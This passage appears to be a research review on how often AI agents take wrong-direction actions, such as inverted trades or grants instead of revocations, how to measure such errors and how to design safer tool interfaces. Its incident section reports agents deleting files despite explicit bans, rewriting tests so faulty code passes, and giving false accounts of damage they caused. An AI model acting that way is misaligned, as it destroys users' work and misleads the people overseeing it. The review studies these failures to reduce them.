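A professional who bought on blue may have forgotten which colour was good (a lapse), remembered but ticked the wrong box (a slip), or misunderstood how the signals worked (a mistake). The published percentage combines all three. Hansen and Lee point out that nobody recorded the professionals' reasons.

The models were asked for reasons, but the required answer format put both actions before the explanations. Each model therefore committed to its trades before it wrote any justification, so the justification may only rationalise them.

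Claude 3.5 got every trade backwards, which fits a mistake better than a slip, because slips are normally intermittent. The model may have read "red" as the bad signal throughout and traded correctly on that belief. It may equally have registered the rule but followed a stronger association between green and buying every time, which would be a persistent capture error. When asked separately what colours mean in finance, all four models associated green with rising markets and red with falling ones, so the association alone cannot explain why only one of them inverted every trade.

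The researchers could help separate these explanations by asking the model which colour indicates a value of 100 before asking it for a trade. If the model answers "green", it has misunderstood the rule. If it answers "red" and then buys on green, it could state the rule but did not follow it when trading.

Even that result might not count as a slip. One Llama 3 agent explained that green was more likely when the asset was worthless, which was correct under the swapped rule. It then chose to buy on green at 50, because there was still a 30 per cent chance that the asset was worth 100 and "the expected value is 50". The expected value was actually 30, so the agent had interpreted the signal correctly but miscalculated, much like the poker agent that stated its betting rule and then argued itself out of following it.

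The experiment also differs from a user's order because the models chose whether to buy or sell, and Hansen and Lee judged that choice against the signal. An agent told to "buy 100 shares" has no calculation to do, so its rate of inverted orders could be much lower than these figures. The experiment did not measure that rate.

### Acting against written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, researchers can compare the reasoning with the action. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) lists "reasoning-action mismatch" as one of 14 types of failure, and puts it at 13.2 per cent across 1,642 records of runs by teams of agents. The models were older, and another language model applied most of the labels.

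*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to 310 runs in which agents using newer models had to diagnose faults in computer systems. It reports the mismatch in 31 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 92 per cent of failed runs for Kimi K2 and 94 per cent of runs for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures count whole runs, and each run contains many actions, so a model could reach 94 per cent while acting on its reasoning most of the time.

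Sebin and colleagues describe agents that identified the correct next step and then ran a redundant, irrelevant or unrelated command. They don't describe any of these commands as the opposite of the intended one. An agent that decides to check a server's memory but checks its network instead wastes a step and leaves the server unchanged. It is unclear how much harm the mismatches did, because the article first lists them among the failures that make a run "likely dead" and later among those from which an agent can recover.

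Such labels may be unreliable when a model assigns them. *Diagnosing with Insights* tested automatic diagnosis on 303 runs in which the researchers had planted a failure of a known type. A language model that read the record and judged it named the right type in 18 to 21 per cent of runs. The researchers' own system, AgentScope, which first breaks the run into steps and checks each for specific faults, reached 42 to 46 per cent. The failure types and data differed from those in the IBM and Berkeley work, so these accuracy figures may not apply there. Still, a rate of 31 or 94 per cent that depends on a model's judgement could be much too high or much too low.

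AgentScope's category "action mismatch" covers any action that contradicts the reasoning just before it. To detect one, the system prompts a language model to check whether the tool called and its arguments match the purpose of the previous step. The model classifies any mismatch as misuse of a tool, a missing action, a substituted action or imagined progress. If an agent wrote "now I will grant Maria access" and called "revoke_access", the error would probably count as a substituted action, but so would many harmless swaps. The study doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers planted roughly equal numbers of each type of failure.

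Schmied and colleagues used a more exact standard, since they could calculate the right action. They asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to follow a known strategy for the button game. It gives each button a score, made up of its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried, and the player presses the button with the highest score. The model had to write out the strategy, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written calculations. Yet even with a correct calculation, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58 per cent of cases, and the button its own calculation favoured in only 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64 per cent.)

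This is strong evidence that a correct calculation in the text does not guarantee the matching action. But the errors all favoured buttons that had already given high rewards, so the gap may be specific to exploring untried options. When Schmied and colleagues made the agents try every button once at the start, the same model came close to the best possible play. The ten buttons also have no opposites, so pressing the wrong one forgoes some reward, whereas selling instead of buying moves a holding away from its target.

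*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) placed agents in a simulated asset market and found a "remarkably strong" link between what they expected prices to do and how they traded. The agents had human-like biases, such as extrapolating from past prices, but they acted on the expectations they stated. Because the link is an average, agents could still have placed an occasional inverted order. If the link holds for trading agents in general, though, most of their wrong-direction trades will start with a bad forecast or a misread signal, and the order will match what the agent believed.

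## What incident reports and agent logs say about frequency

Nobody has published a rate of wrong-direction actions that covers more than one kind of task. Untrained open models would have reversed 6 to 29 per cent of the phone switches that were already set correctly, while the trading models inverted almost no trades under the usual colours. A rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Public incident reports and logs of agents at work are closer to everyday use than either test. The reports show that agents make these errors and that some cause significant losses, but not how common the errors are. Researchers could calculate a rate from the logs, but so far they have used them to count other kinds of error.

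### What to divide the errors by

The same errors can give very different rates, depending on what they are divided by. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks with 50 tool calls each. Five of the calls in each task have an inverse, such as granting access or switching on a setting, and ten of the tasks contain one wrong-direction action each. The error rate is then 1% of tasks, 0.02% of all calls, or 0.2% of calls that have an inverse.

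| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10 / 50,000 | 0.02 per cent |
| Opportunities (calls that have an inverse) | 10 / 5,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| Tasks | 10 / 1,000 | 1 per cent |

The rate per opportunity is the best one for comparing agents. A rate per call would make an agent look safer if it read 40 files before changing one setting, only because it made 40 calls that could not have gone in the wrong direction. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a job needs the rate per task, which depends on the length of the job. If errors are independent and the chance of one at each opportunity is *p*, the chance of at least one error in a task with *m* opportunities is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. At 0.2 per cent per opportunity, this is about 1 per cent for a task with five opportunities and 18 per cent for one with 100.

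Opportunities for error can be hard to count. If a setting is already right, the agent should make no call, so the opportunity is visible only in the user's request. After a user forbids deletions, every later step is an opportunity to break the ban.

Researchers have used all three denominators, but for other errors. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, measures errors per call by counting the calls whose output contains an error keyword. It describes this rate as a lower bound that "ignores semantic errors". If an agent sold shares instead of buying them, the order would normally go through without an error message, so the call would count as correct. The benchmark also measures a rate per opportunity, the proportion of an agent's file writes that go to files it has not read.

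*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests coding agents for changes that nobody requested and reports rates per task. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of cases. These errors concern the wrong object or scope, and a per-task rate does not show how many unrelated files an agent changed in each task.

### 290 reports of misused files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61), perhaps because many people use them. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated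 attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

The model was a cause in 168 reports, and in 130 of them it took a wrong action. Within those 130, it pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the scope of the task in 50 and misused a tool in 27, with some reports counted more than once. The clearest inversions are in the "wrong goal" group, where one agent deleted years of teaching materials when it should have archived the files it couldn't categorise, and another deleted a directory it was supposed to rename. But the same group includes agents that rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass, which is not an error of direction. In 56 reports, which partly overlap with the 130, the model ignored an explicit instruction (38), had lost it from its context (28), or both.

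The study lists every report with a one-line description, but the list does not allow a firm count of wrong-direction actions. Only three descriptions come close to a plain inversion. Two are the archiving and renaming cases. In the third, an agent asked to move a file proposed deleting the whole folder, but a permission prompt stopped it. A few others are ambiguous. An agent asked to add code deleted existing code, and one asked to read a folder overwrote a research document with summaries. These agents destroyed something the user wanted to keep, but they may have acted on the wrong object rather than in the wrong direction. The case closest to a reversal error is one in which Copilot restored deleted files when the user reopened a session.

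Forbidden acts are much more common in the list. At least 15 descriptions mention an instruction or rule against what the agent did. For example, Claude Code destroyed three days of work when it discarded a set of saved changes with an explicitly banned command. Codex deleted a project directory four times in one session after the user had told it not to delete anything.

The total could therefore be three or about 20, depending on how strictly one applies the definition. The descriptions rarely include the user's exact words or the state of the files beforehand, and the list does not give a cause for each report. Someone could get a better count by reading the original reports, most of which are public.

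The study also examines the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of cases, apologised in 21 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. An agent's statement that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that it acted in the right direction. In the reports that show whether the user could recover, 40 per cent of cases were unrecoverable (23 per cent total losses and 17 per cent partial ones). That figure probably overstates how often such damage is permanent, because a user who quickly restores a file has little reason to report the incident.

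### Why incident reports give no rate

The 130 wrong actions can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many file operations agents carried out in those two years or what fraction of their errors people reported. The number of operations must be enormous, since coding agents have millions of users and a single session can involve hundreds of file operations.

*The Agent Incident Registry* has the same problem with its 487 records, and it warns against using them to estimate failure rates because the counts depend on who publishes and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action, and 24 per cent of these involved real harm. That share rises to 31 per cent without the largest single source, an independent research site, and to 40 per cent without the ten largest. The registry cites a precedent from aviation, where NASA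 collects voluntary reports from flight crews and others and states that they cannot show how often a problem occurs. The errors that pilots described to Fitts and Jones in the 1940s cannot show this either.

The relative frequency of errors depends on where researchers look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts 397 failures from academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub into the same 65 types. Agents misusing tools accounted for 2.8 per cent of the failures from papers and 14.9 per cent of those from GitHub. The difference may reflect what academics choose to study and what developers choose to report.

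Incident reports are more useful for showing how an error can happen than how often it does. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a coding agent was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club. The agent was working from an outdated record of what existed when it ran a command that destroys cloud resources, deleting the live database and its automated snapshots. This looks like a mode error, since the command might have suited the situation in the old record. One such case is enough to justify testing agents with outdated records, but it doesn't show how many similar jobs went well.

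### Counting errors in complete logs

A log of every run, including the successful ones, supplies the missing total needed to calculate how often errors occur. In *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), for example, four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 examined the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws, to decide whether each was a real flaw or a false alarm. Together they produced 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps, where a step is one piece of reasoning and the tool call that follows it.

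Dar used a small model to score 11,760 sampled steps for local mistakes, then sorted the 594 highest-scoring steps into categories. The table gives each agent's results per 1,000 steps.

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool arguments | 8.7 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Repeating a call after it had failed or been answered | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
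| Drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty search | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Inefficient investigation | 16.8 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 27.0 |

The runs averaged about eight steps, so 7 to 19 wrong arguments per 1,000 steps is roughly one in every 6 to 17 runs. Dar describes the figures as lower bounds because only the top 5 per cent of steps went into the categories. That cut-off limits the total for all mistakes to about 50 per 1,000 steps. The four rows total about 43 on average, close to the limit, so the true rates could be much higher.

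None of these mistakes could have been a wrong-direction action, because the agents had tools only for reading files, searching and looking things up. A typical wrong argument was a path to a file that didn't exist. The rates can't be applied to agents that move money or change permissions, but the same method can be used to study them, because it involves checking complete runs for errors that nobody complained about and dividing the count by the number of steps.

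Even a complete log may not show what the tool did. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell calls (text commands to the operating system) that six developers' coding agents made on Windows over 11 weeks. About a quarter of the calls contained text that the software between the model and the target program might alter, such as code, backslashes or very long arguments. In Claude Code's Bash tool, the software altered 12.0 per cent of these vulnerable calls. The rate over all calls would have been much lower. When backslashes were altered, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7 per cent of cases.

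Yang and colleagues do not describe any alteration that reversed a command, although losing an argument could in principle do so. Their finding matters for counting wrong-direction actions because a log normally contains the call the model wrote and the result it received, but not the call that reached the program. Judges working from the logs alone blamed the model for 95.1 per cent of the failures, although software between the model and the program had caused more than half.

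Another approach is to look for moments when a user objects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories and counted a problem when a developer visibly pushed back. They sorted the problems into seven forms, including misreading what the developer wanted and breaking the developer's rules. The number of sessions is known, but the method misses errors that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment.

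The overall rate of problems fell over time, while constraint violations grew as a share of the total. Violations could still have become less common. If problems fell from 20 to 10 per 100 sessions, for example, and the share of violations rose from 10 to 15 per cent, violations would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per 100 sessions.

### Failure taxonomies without a category for direction

Researchers are unlikely to count an error that has no category in their coding scheme. *Beyond the Leaderboard* merged more than 60 error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, such as tool-calling errors, planning failures and coordination failures between agents. None of the six concerns direction, and neither does any of the types that Li, Bahsoon and Chen discuss. In their scheme, an inverted call would probably count as tool misuse, which accounts for 189 of the 1,593 records, or as a mismatch between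 plan and execution, which accounts for 29.

*AgentRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs, uses a checklist to identify whether the agent skipped, reordered or added an action where the rules required a particular one. Under this checklist, a call that does the opposite of the required action would count as one skipped action and one added action, with no record that the two were opposites. The "action mismatch" category in *Diagnosing with Insights* comes closest to identifying such errors, but it covers only actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. It would exclude an agent that misreads "revoke" as "grant" and then grants access, because the action matches the reasoning.

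One error scheme, in *ENACT* (2025), does include direction. The paper tests how well models understand physical interactions from a first-person view, and it lists "polarity inversion" as a separate error type from naming the wrong object or the wrong relation, with examples from GPT-5. The models only made predictions and did not call any tools, but the scheme shows that a direction category is workable.

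Where inverted calls have no category of their own, they may be counted as misused tools, wrong arguments or misunderstood requests, so the lack of a category is not evidence that they are rare.

### How many trials a rare error needs

A rate that sounds negligible can still produce regular errors. The nuclear handbook's estimate for a person turning a conventional control the wrong way was 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If an agent did equally well at every opportunity, the chance of at least one wrong-direction action in 1,000 would be

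1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.39.

In 10,000 actions, the expected number of errors would be five, and the chance of avoiding all of them less than 1 per cent.

Showing that an agent is this reliable takes a large test. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no errors in *n* trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.03 after 100 error-free trials, and lowering it to 0.0005 takes about 6,000.

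Even a very good agent might fail such a test because of a single error. The table shows how many trials the tester needs if the test allows some errors, and how likely an agent with a true error rate of 0.0001 (five times better than required) is to pass. The tester has to choose the row before the test starts.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.0005 | Chance that the better agent passes |
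|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55 per cent |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75 per cent |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87 per cent |
| 3 | 15,500 | 93 per cent |

These numbers assume that the trials are independent, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inverted every trade once red became the good signal, but a test of 6,000 trades with the usual colours would probably have shown an error rate below 0.05 per cent and missed the problem. If a tester repeats 60 tasks 100 times each, and the agent tends to get a given task either always right or always wrong, the 6,000 trials provide little more information than 60 trials would, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 5 per cent.

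### A test that would measure the rate

A direct test would give agents realistic requests in a simulated system and vary the direction of the request and the starting state. The directions need to be balanced because an agent that always granted access would score well if most requests were to grant it. The starting states do too, because a reversal error can occur only when the setting starts in the desired state.

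The tester would also have to record both the call and the end state. The table shows why for a system with separate commands to grant and revoke access.

| Request | Access at the start | Access after the correct response | Access after the opposite call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | No | Yes | No (unchanged) |
| Grant | Yes | Yes | No (reversed) |
| Revoke | Yes | No | Yes (unchanged) |
| Revoke | No | No | Yes (reversed) |

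In the first and third rows, the opposite call leaves the same end state as doing nothing, so a test that checked only the end state couldn't distinguish the two. Purchases and sales don't have this problem, because an inverted order always changes the holding. Each trial would therefore have one of four main outcomes: the correct response, the opposite call, wrongly failing to act, or an error in the object or amount.

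Twelve inverse pairs, two directions and two starting states make 48 combinations. With 125 different tasks for each, the test would have 6,000 trials. The tasks should vary in wording, in length and in how the tool expresses direction (by its name, an option, a sign or a negatively named flag), and some requests should arrive late in a long session. A separate set of tasks would be needed for prohibitions, where the opportunity for error lasts as long as the ban.

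A test of this size could set an upper limit of 0.05 per cent on the overall rate, but 125 error-free trials of a single combination would set a limit of only about 2.4 per cent for that combination. The overall rate would also apply only to the balanced mixture in the test. To estimate the rate in real use, the tester would need to weight each combination by how often it occurs in the service's logs.

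Companies that run agents could make a first estimate with less work by searching their own logs for calls that are soon followed by their inverse. For example, an agent might grant Maria access and revoke it two minutes later. A reviewer would read the original request to see whether the second call corrected an error or the user had changed their mind. This search would miss errors that nobody corrected, so the reviewer would also have to check a random sample of the remaining calls that have an inverse.

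## Designing tools so that the wrong direction is harder to choose

Developers can make wrong-direction actions rarer without first measuring how often they happen, because some tool designs remove a cause of them. Designers of human interfaces have long worked this way. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), Norman derived design rules from the action slips he had classified two years earlier. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists the main ones. Designers should give better feedback about the system's state to prevent mode errors, avoid overlapping command sequences to prevent capture errors, and provide reminders for people who forget what they intended to do. They should also keep commands consistent, because inconsistency causes errors too. Since people will make errors whatever the design, the system should also limit the harm errors can do.

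Norman wrote his rules for people who look at screens and control panels. A person can see a switch the whole time, but a model has no information about the switch's position unless something has put it into the context. Tools differ only in their text, so they can't be distinguished by shape, colour or place as buttons can. The table adapts the rules to these differences.

| Rule | Slip it guards against | Version for an agent's tools |
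|---|---|---|
| Make the state visible | Mode errors | Return the current state with every result |
| Make different actions look different | Description and capture errors | Give opposite tools names and descriptions that differ clearly |
| Keep commands consistent | Habits carried over from another command | Express direction with the same field and words in every tool |
| Remind the user of intentions | Loss of activation | Include active prohibitions and finished steps in results |
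| Make errors harmless or reversible | Any slip | Prefer commands that are safe to repeat, and store the previous state |

### Four ways to change a user's access

Suppose a user asks an agent to make sure Maria has access to the payroll folder. The developer could give the agent a toggle, an absolute command, or separate tools for granting and revoking access. A fourth option is a guarded command, an absolute command that also names the state the agent expects to find. If the actual state is different, the tool changes nothing and returns an error.

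The table shows what happens on the first attempt if the agent uses the toggle only when it believes Maria lacks access, but sends the other commands regardless of what it believes.

| Design | Agent is right about Maria's access | Maria has access, but the agent believes she doesn't | Maria lacks access, but the agent believes she has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle: `toggle_access("maria")` | Maria ends with access | Maria loses access | No call; Maria stays without access |
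| Absolute: `set_access("maria", "allowed")` | Maria ends with access | Maria keeps access | Maria gains access |
| Guarded: `set_access("maria", "allowed", expected="denied")`, or `"allowed"` if the agent believes she has access | Maria ends with access | Call fails; Maria keeps access | Call fails; Maria stays without access |
| Separate: `grant_access("maria")` | Maria ends with access | Maria keeps access | Maria gains access |

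If the agent is wrong about the current state 10 per cent of the time, the toggle ends in the wrong state 10 per cent of the time. Only some of these errors are reversals. If Maria already has access in one request out of ten, and the agent is equally likely to be wrong whether or not she has it, the agent will remove her access in 1 per cent of requests and fail to grant it in 9 per cent.

The absolute command and the separate tools avoid this problem only if the agent sends the command every time. If the agent wrongly believes Maria already has access and skips the call, she will remain without it. So the developer should tell the agent to send the command even when it seems unnecessary.

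An absolute command is still open to a reversed argument. If the agent writes "denied" instead of "allowed" in 1 per cent of calls, the command ends in the wrong state 1 per cent of the time. An agent with a toggle can get the desired state wrong too. If it does so at the same rate, and independently of its errors about the current state, the toggle ends in the wrong state in 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.8 per cent of cases. (The two errors cancel out when they happen together.)

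The guarded command fails visibly when the agent is wrong about the current state. The agent then has to read the state and try again, so this design is slower than a plain absolute command and, for the request about Maria, no safer. It is useful when someone else may have changed the state for a good reason. For example, an agent might renew access for everyone on a list that it read an hour ago. If the security team has revoked Maria's access since then, `set_access("maria", "allowed")` restores it. With `expected="allowed"` added, the call fails and Maria stays locked out.

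The guard still lets a call through if the state has changed and then changed back, because the state matches the expected value. Checking a version number that rises with every change solves this. The guard also cannot detect a reversed argument from an agent that knows the current state. If Maria has access, `set_access("maria", "denied", expected="allowed")` will pass the check and remove it.

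Separate tools put the direction in the name, which lets a developer treat the two directions differently. A developer can give an agent that only onboards new staff `grant_access` without `revoke_access`, so it cannot revoke anyone's access through these tools. With a single `set_access` tool, the harness would have to inspect the argument of every call to enforce the same limit. However, separate tools require the model to choose between two similar names. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tools and wrong parameters as the most common failures, especially when names are as similar as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". It isn't known whether models confuse two tool names more often than two argument values, so developers can't yet use error rates to choose between separate tools and an absolute command.

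### A test of guarded and repeatable commands

A toggle is also risky when a reply gets lost. Suppose the agent toggles Maria's access on, the connection drops, and the agent sees only a timeout. Retrying would switch her access off if the first call went through, but not retrying would leave her without access if it didn't. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that better reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice here, because the agent sees the same timeout in both cases. The tool can either let the agent find out what happened or make the same next step safe in both cases. An absolute command makes retrying safe, because sending "allowed" twice has the same effect as sending it once.

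Wang tested such measures with agents running on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison changed only the tool interface and kept the task, starting state, model and injected failure the same.

In one of Wang's tests, the data went out of date or the agent lost its permission before it acted. Commands with stronger safeguards, such as writes that succeed only if the record's version has not changed, reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 percentage points over 72 matched pairs of runs (95 per cent interval 30.6 to 68.1). In another test, the action went through but the reply was lost. Interfaces designed to handle lost replies reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Wang did not count reversals, but repeating a toggle undoes the first action, so the result supports replacing toggles with commands that can be repeated without further effect.

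These reductions apply only when the failure occurs. Wang caused the failures on purpose and says the results do not show how common such failures are in real use. If replies get lost in one call out of 10,000, even a perfect remedy prevents at most one duplicate per 10,000 calls.

### What happens when developers rename tools

An experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives a reason to be cautious about inventing more distinctive tool names, even though Norman's rule that different actions should look different might suggest it. The researchers took about 1,000 requests and created several versions of each. They changed only the correct tool's name (for example, from "book_flight" to "trip_reservation"), rewrote its description, or added tools with similar names, while making sure that the correct tool could still do the job. The table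 shows how often, in per cent, four recent models chose a wrong or nonexistent tool with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Model | Original tools | Correct tool renamed | Description rewritten | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 14.6 | 20.3 |

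Renaming the correct tool made errors about four to five times as frequent. Swain and Guttmann estimated a far larger, hundredfold effect for controls that violate a strong expectation, but the cause may be similar. The researchers asked six open models which tool they would call for a request, without showing them a list, and the models often gave the same name repeatedly. When the available tool had a different name and description, errors rose with the strength of this preference. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the error rate was 18.3 per cent in the fifth of requests with the weakest preference and 79.0 per cent in the fifth with the strongest. When the tool matched the preference, the rate stayed at about 5 or 6 per cent.

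Some of these errors would do no harm, because a call to a nonexistent tool fails. Some of the new names were also less informative than the old ones, such as "geo_obs_historical" for a past-weather tool. The experiment therefore shows that unfamiliar names can cause errors, but not that all renaming does. It also didn't measure how often a model chose the opposite tool.

Both tools in an inverse pair should probably have conventional names. "Grant_access" and "revoke_access" are familiar and start with different words. If a developer kept "grant_access" but called its opposite "acl_entry_remove", a model asked to revoke access might choose "grant_access" because the name is more familiar. A developer could check the names by asking the model what it would call each tool, without showing it the tool list.

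Tool descriptions also affect which tool an agent chooses, and they are easier to change. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) compared descriptions of an agent's skills in a working product, including some that people had tuned by hand. A single rewrite by a language model achieved most of the available improvement in sending requests to the right skill. But *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* found that wording can also distort the choice between identical tools, so the descriptions of opposite tools should be equally plain.

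### What a schema can and cannot prevent

A schema is a formal description of the arguments a tool accepts. It can list the permitted values so that the program can reject any others. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends this and gives `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)` as an example of bad design, because a model could set both values to true. A single field that accepts only "on" or "off" rules out this contradiction, but the model can still write "off" when the user asked for "on".

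In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same tool rules as prose, as a schema, or as a schema with detailed error messages. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not valid calls that were wrong for the task. The test used only one very small model (half a billion parameters), which completed none of the tasks in any condition, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

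Examples can show conventions that a schema leaves out, such as whether a refund of 100 should be entered as +100 or −100. Anthropic reports that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72 to 90 per cent in its internal tests. But OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse, so developers need to test the examples on the model they use.

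The companies' other advice rests mostly on experience. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends giving each tool a distinct purpose and each argument an unambiguous name, such as "user_id" instead of "user". Anthropic also found that putting a service's name at the start or the end of a tool's name affected results, and that the effect varied between models. OpenAI suggests that developers not ask a model for information the program already has. This could prevent some wrong-direction errors completely. If a user presses a button marked "Request money", the program can offer the agent only the tool for requests, so the agent cannot send Daniel $30 by mistake.

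### Measures inferred from research on people

Several further measures follow from human factors, or from tests of related failures in models. Nobody seems to have tested them on inverse pairs.

- **Positive names for flags.** `access="allowed"` states the result directly and so avoids the extra step of reasoning that `disabled=false` requires.

- **A required direction with no default.** If a field such as "side" is required, a call that leaves it out fails instead of falling back on a default. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, invalid arguments come back to the caller as an error, so the agent can correct the call. A required field does nothing about a model that fills it in with the wrong word.

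- **A direction separate from the amount.** A payment tool could take "charge" or "refund" in one field and accept only positive amounts in another. A missing minus sign could then no longer turn a refund into a charge.

- **One convention for all tools.** Warrick's participants made more errors on a conventional knob when the knob next to it was unconventional. A set of tools in which one takes `active=true` and another `disabled=false` mixes conventions in a similar way.

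Reporting the state before and after each action has somewhat better support. If a tool returns only "success", the agent gets the same reply whether it granted or revoked Maria's access. A reply such as `before: "allowed", after: "denied"` shows the direction, so an agent that was supposed to grant access could notice the error. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that problems with automated systems came from poor design, including inadequate feedback, rather than from automation itself. In Wang's experiment, tools that let agents check the actual outcome reduced incorrect final reports by 27.8 percentage points, although the benefit differed greatly between models. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a study of how agents fill in arguments, also recommends well-organised results in a uniform style. But this feedback arrives after the action, so it can help the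 agent notice an error but not prevent it.

Tagging finished items could prevent some repeated actions, as the nuclear handbook estimates it does for valves. A tool could store the number of the request that last changed Maria's access as a tag, and refuse to process that request again. This is safer than adding a note to the model's context, because some of the agents in Wu and colleagues' tests clicked a switch even when the prompt gave its true state. The tool should also keep checking Maria's actual access, since someone may have changed it after the tool wrote the tag.

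### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol lets developers attach labels to their tools. A client, the program that connects the agent to the tools, can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Label | What it means when true | What a client should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change anything | False |
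| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, and does not only add things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The label for repeatable tools comes closest to being useful against reversals. A client could use it to stop an agent from automatically retrying a toggle, which, unlike an absolute command, isn't repeatable. But a missing label also counts as "not repeatable", and many developers publish tools without labels, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). A client therefore can't tell a toggle from an unlabelled absolute command.

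None of the labels shows whether an action goes in the direction the user wanted. Tools for buying and selling shares could have identical labels, and a single `set_access` tool has one set of labels for both directions. Separate tools can have different labels, with `revoke_access` marked as destructive and `grant_access` as purely additive, but this can make matters worse. If a user asks the agent to remove a former employee's access and the agent grants access instead, a client that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions will let the call through. The label on `grant_access` is correct, but no fixed description of a tool can reveal a mismatch between the call and the request.

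The labels are also only hints. A developer can mislabel a tool by accident or on purpose, and according to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, clients should not base decisions on labels from untrusted sources. When a task needs no changes, withholding the tools that can make changes is safer. The project mentions GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users have switched on.

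A company that controls both the tools and the client could add its own label for tools that reverse each other. For example, a developer could use the protocol's field for extra information to record that `revoke_access` is the inverse of `grant_access`. The client could then apply closer checks to calls that have an opposite. Other companies' clients would ignore the label.

### What safer designs cost

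Every tool definition takes up space in the model's context. In an example from Anthropic, 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything, or roughly 950 tokens each. At that average, splitting ten tools into separate tools for each direction would add about 9,500 tokens. It would also give the model more tools to choose from. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, and ten inverse pairs would already make 20. An absolute command with a direction field avoids the extra definitions, which is a good reason to prefer it when both directions need the same permissions.

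Some harnesses load only the tools that the model finds by searching. Anthropic reports that this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent in internal tests with large tool collections. But a search could return only one tool of an inverse pair. If a search for "payroll access" finds `grant_access` but not `revoke_access`, a model that needs to revoke access might call `grant_access`. Loading both tools whenever the search finds either would prevent this, unless the developer has deliberately withheld one.

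Guarded commands take longer, because the agent may have to read the state first and will sometimes have to repeat a failed call. Reporting the state before and after an action adds a little text to every result. For payments and permissions, the extra time and text seem minor compared with the harm of a reversal, but a plain absolute command is probably enough for a desk lamp.

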